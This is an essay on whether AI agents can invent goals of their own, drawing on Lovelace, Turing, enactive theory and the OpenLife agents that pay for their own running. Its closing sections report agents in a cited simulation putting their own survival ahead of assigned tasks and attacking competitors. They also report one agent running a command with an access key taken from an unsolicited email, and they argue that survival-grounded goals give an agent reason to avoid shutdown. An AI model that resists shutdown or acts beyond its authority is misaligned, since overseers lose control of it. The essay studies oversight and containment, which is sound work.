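People doubted that machines could have ideas of their own long before electronic computers existed. In *Notes by the Translator*, published in 1843, Ada Lovelace discussed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to do. She did expect it to influence science indirectly, because arranging formulas for the machine would show people their own subject in a new light. Libarynth's *the analytical engine* reproduces the passage.

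In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave several replies to Lovelace's objection. He asked who can be certain that their own original work didn't grow from what others had taught them. He also said that machines often surprised him, because a person can know a machine's instructions without knowing everything that follows from them. A defender of Lovelace could answer that surprise is evidence more about the observer than the machine, and Turing expected that answer.

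Turing's third reply, which compares minds to piles of nuclear fuel, is the closest to task invention. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most minds resemble the small pile, since an idea put to them produces less than one new idea on average. He asked whether a machine could be made to resemble the large one. Gwern's count of pairs of notes has the same threshold. Above it, each idea leads to more than one new idea on average, so a person may have supplied the first idea but not the later ones.

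### Are all the goals borrowed?

The modern objection is that every such system's goals are not its own, because people gave it a reward, a prompt or human text to imitate. This objection doesn't depend on programmers foreseeing everything a system does. An agent rewarded for its own learning progress still follows a reward that its designers chose. A language-model agent with its prompt removed has still learned from human writing what people like to do.

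Nachkov and colleagues, whose agent wrote calculators and prime-number checkers, accept much of this. They argue that no system is absolutely open-ended, because its architecture, objectives and environment always constrain it. Even a vague instruction to maximise its long-term creative impact would limit the goals an agent sets. Their own agent didn't explore its files unless the system prompt encouraged it to. They therefore aim for something weaker, an agent that is limited by its implementation but behaves as if it weren't, so that it appears to choose its own goals.

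Every system has limits, but they don't determine which goals it pursues. English grammar, for example, restricts which sentences people can write but doesn't determine what they write about. Whether a system appears to choose its goals depends on how much the observer knows, so that appearance doesn't show whether the goals are its own.

We can judge whether a goal is the system's own by three standards. The goal meets the causal standard if nobody specified it, the control standard if the system can revise or drop it for reasons of its own, and the biological standard if it serves the system's continued existence. We can apply all three to an agent on the island that decides to build a tower of ten cubes.

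### Did anyone specify the tower?

Cloos and colleagues observed agents building towers both with and without being told to. During the 30 hours, each session opened with the word "Begin", and some agents built towers. In the later tests, the opening message told the agent to build the tallest tower it could. By the causal standard, building a tower was the agent's own goal only in the first case, even if the towers looked identical.

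Many cases fall in between. "Build something" suggests a tower more strongly than "be curious" does. Researchers can measure an instruction's influence by removing it and comparing how often agents build towers. If the rate stays the same, the instruction probably didn't lead to the tower. The five runs without a curious persona were a rough version of this test.

Nobody can run the same test on the training text, because an untrained language model couldn't act at all. The designers also put twelve stackable cubes on the island. The tower meets the causal standard in the sense that nobody asked for it, but people had made it a likely choice.

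### Can the agent give the tower up?

By the control standard, a goal is the agent's own if it can change in response to what the agent learns. Suppose the agent stops building its tower at seven cubes because it has learned that taller towers fall over, or because it would rather find out why they fall. The tower was then its own goal, even if the idea came from a book.

Control is different from determination. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists "goal persistence" as one dimension of agency, meaning that a system changes its strategy to keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles. An agent that kept stacking cubes whatever happened would score high on persistence but fail the control standard. An agent that abandoned the tower at the first distraction would fail it too. We can't tell these cases apart from a single action. Similarly, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026)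 says that one action doesn't show whether a system is keeping a commitment or adapting to uncertainty.

The island software can save and resume both the world and the agent, so researchers could test control directly. They could start many copies from the point where the tower is seven cubes high, then make taller towers unstable in some copies and change only the colour of the cubes in others. If the agent has control, it should revise its goal more often when taller towers are unstable. If it is just stubborn or erratic, it should revise its goal about equally often in both groups.

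The evidence suggests that some agents have partial control over their goals. One agent checked its apparent juggling record without being asked, then withdrew it. By contrast, GPT-5 kept making the same potion long after it had nothing left to learn from doing so.

The island agents could rewrite their knowledge file, but their persona file was marked read-only. An agent could drop the tower because it was bored, but it wasn't permitted to change the sentence describing it as easily bored. Requiring an agent to have chosen every disposition behind its reasons would lead to an endless regress, because it would need earlier dispositions to choose with. This is a problem for the objection that a reason isn't the agent's own if people wrote the disposition behind it.

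### Does the tower keep the agent going?

The biological standard avoids this regress by grounding goals in survival. It comes from enactive theories, which hold that minds arise from a living body's activity in its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, use a definition that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, which has three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
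- **Normativity.** What it needs to survive determines what is good or bad for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system itself, more than its surroundings, is the source of what it does to meet those needs.

Their standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism makes the parts of the cell, including the membrane that separates it from the water. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad because of how it keeps itself alive. It also does the swimming itself. This last condition excludes cases like a nurse looking after a patient, where the care serves the patient's needs but isn't the patient's action.

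Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. A model doesn't build or maintain itself, and its training objective comes from outside. It also mostly reacts to prompts, although they grant that running it in a loop with memory and tools makes it somewhat more the source of its actions.

The tower also fails the standard, because building it doesn't help the agent keep running and the agent loses nothing essential if the tower collapses. A child's tower of blocks doesn't feed the child either, but Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this case because they don't restrict the standard to metabolism. They think people are also networks of habits that sustain themselves through action, so a philosopher's goal of writing a good paper helps preserve their identity as a philosopher.

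This extension makes the standard more plausible for people but harder to apply to machines. The island agent that kept drawing figures used its notes to continue the series. That looks a little like a self-sustaining habit, though it depended mostly on the hourly restarts and the researchers' computers.

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria it uses are its own. A reinforcement learning agent can evaluate its behaviour, but a designer still defines the reward it uses to do so. They think intrinsic motivation brings an agent closer to having its own criteria, but not all the way. They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and suggest it could mean preserving battery charge, intact hardware or learned competence. If an engineer has to choose among these,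 people have supplied the agent's most basic need as well as its reward.

### Did people choose their own drives?

People didn't choose their drives or their culture. A child who enjoys stacking blocks didn't decide to enjoy it, and adults usually supplied the blocks. If a goal is borrowed whenever its causes lie outside the system, then all human goals are borrowed, and the objection applies to people as much as to machines. This is essentially Turing's first reply, and it succeeds against that version of the objection.

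The comparison is weaker in other respects. Unlike evolution, a developer chooses a model's dispositions for a purpose and can change them later. Parents have purposes too, but they can't edit a child's brain. We doubt that a goal is someone's own when another person instilled it and discourages them from questioning it, as in a cult. The same worry about control applies to a machine whose designers fix its drives and prevent it from revising them.

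A language model also draws on far more existing text than a person does. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on the equivalent of about two million books, or what 4,000 people might read in their lifetimes. When a child comes up with a game, we can often rule out that the child had read about it, but we usually can't do so for a language model. Copying is therefore a more plausible explanation for any particular goal the model produces.

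People also have something at stake before anyone gives them a goal, because they have to eat and stay safe. Most software has nothing comparable at stake, but one group has tried to build software that does.

### Agents that have to pay to keep running

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents a budget in place of a metabolism. Every call to the model costs money, and an agent that runs out counts as dead. The agents run on several companies' models and have long-term memory and internet access. A timer wakes them regularly, but nobody assigns them daily tasks. Unlike the island agents, they can rewrite the files that describe who they are. The project had been running for about twelve weeks by mid-June 2026.

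Early on, the timer woke the first agent every five minutes, and it spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description as a message to the next self to wake. The researchers later let the agents set the interval themselves.

The agents then took up different activities. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another turned artificial-life models into animations made of text characters. Sami wrote essays, and made a small game largely because a stranger on a forum had suggested it. Masumori and colleagues measured how easily they could tell the agents apart by their self-directed writing. The score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above where it had started. The score for group conversation stayed near zero.

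The agents had a fixed starting balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, a stranger bought a book of sami's essays for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

It is hard to say how much of this behaviour came from the budget. The platform's original prompt included the line "You have no independent goals" and an instruction not to pursue self-preservation. In late April, the researchers replaced these with a description of the agent as artificial life. Self-initiated activity then rose steeply, but the agent may have been playing the role the new prompt described. The agents could also find out about the project, and people set up the agents' accounts and repaired failures. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't claim to have created artificial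 life.

The results also fit the biological standard poorly. The music is one of the best candidates for a self-chosen goal, but it used up the budget and brought in no money. Earning money served survival, but the researchers had built in that need. Once the allowance began, an agent could keep running without earning anything. A better test would give all the agents the same prompt, pay only some of them unconditionally, and compare the goals they set.

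Masumori and colleagues found that a language model good at solving problems people give it is much worse at finding problems it could solve to keep itself running. This matches the evidence that models are better at choosing methods than goals.

### Who checks a goal that nobody assigned?

Nobody checks a self-set goal before the agent starts on it, whereas a person who assigns a task has at least read it. A goal that came from people can do as much damage as one that is the agent's own, so people need to oversee self-set goals even before settling whose they are.

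Cloos and colleagues suggest that an agent should be free to play where that is safe and should strictly follow instructions elsewhere. An agent driving a car on the road, for example, should not improvise. They warn that training only for play could upset this balance, and they call for extra monitoring and containment while an agent plays. On their island, which is one place set up for play, each agent can reach only its own files and the simulated world, and the software records enough to replay any moment. But people can spot a bad goal in a replay only after the agent has acted on it. That delay is acceptable on an island that resets every hour, but not where an agent can send money or email.

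Hughes and colleagues explain that open-ended systems are especially hard to direct because they often have no well-defined objective that someone could change, and they are unpredictable by design. They suggest limiting exploration, for instance by penalising large side effects. They also want systems that help people understand what the systems produce. If people can't follow the results, they can't give informed guidance, and the system is no longer open-ended for them under Hughes and colleagues' definition.

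They also propose that the system should alert people to unexpected and possibly important results. This would save reviewers a lot of searching, but the system would have to recognise what is important, which current models don't do reliably. For society as a whole, they recommend rules that can change quickly as new results appear, and safety measures that improve after each failure. They consider it an unsolved problem to steer such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

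A list of approved goals would be easy to check, but the system would then only choose from what people wrote, which is the lowest level of task invention. The agent could instead propose a goal and a test of success, then wait for approval before acting. The reviewer would only have to judge whether the goal falls within the agent's authority, even if the reviewer hadn't foreseen it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* similarly argues that we should judge an agent acting for someone by its mandate (its authority, boundaries and responsibilities) as well as by task success.

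Reviewing goals is also much less work than reviewing actions. The six OpenLife agents produced about 70,000 turns of output, more than 800 a day. But approving a goal doesn't make every step towards it safe. One agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. An agent that passes the control standard can also revise its goal after approval, so it would need approval again whenever the goal changed substantially.

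The biological standard also creates a problem, because an agent whose goals serve its continued existence has a reason to avoid being switched off. Masumori and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors. In OpenLife, people can halt any agent, and the researchers haven't seen one try to get around its containment. But the allowance has kept the agents running since May, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what an agent would do if its survival depended on its own actions.
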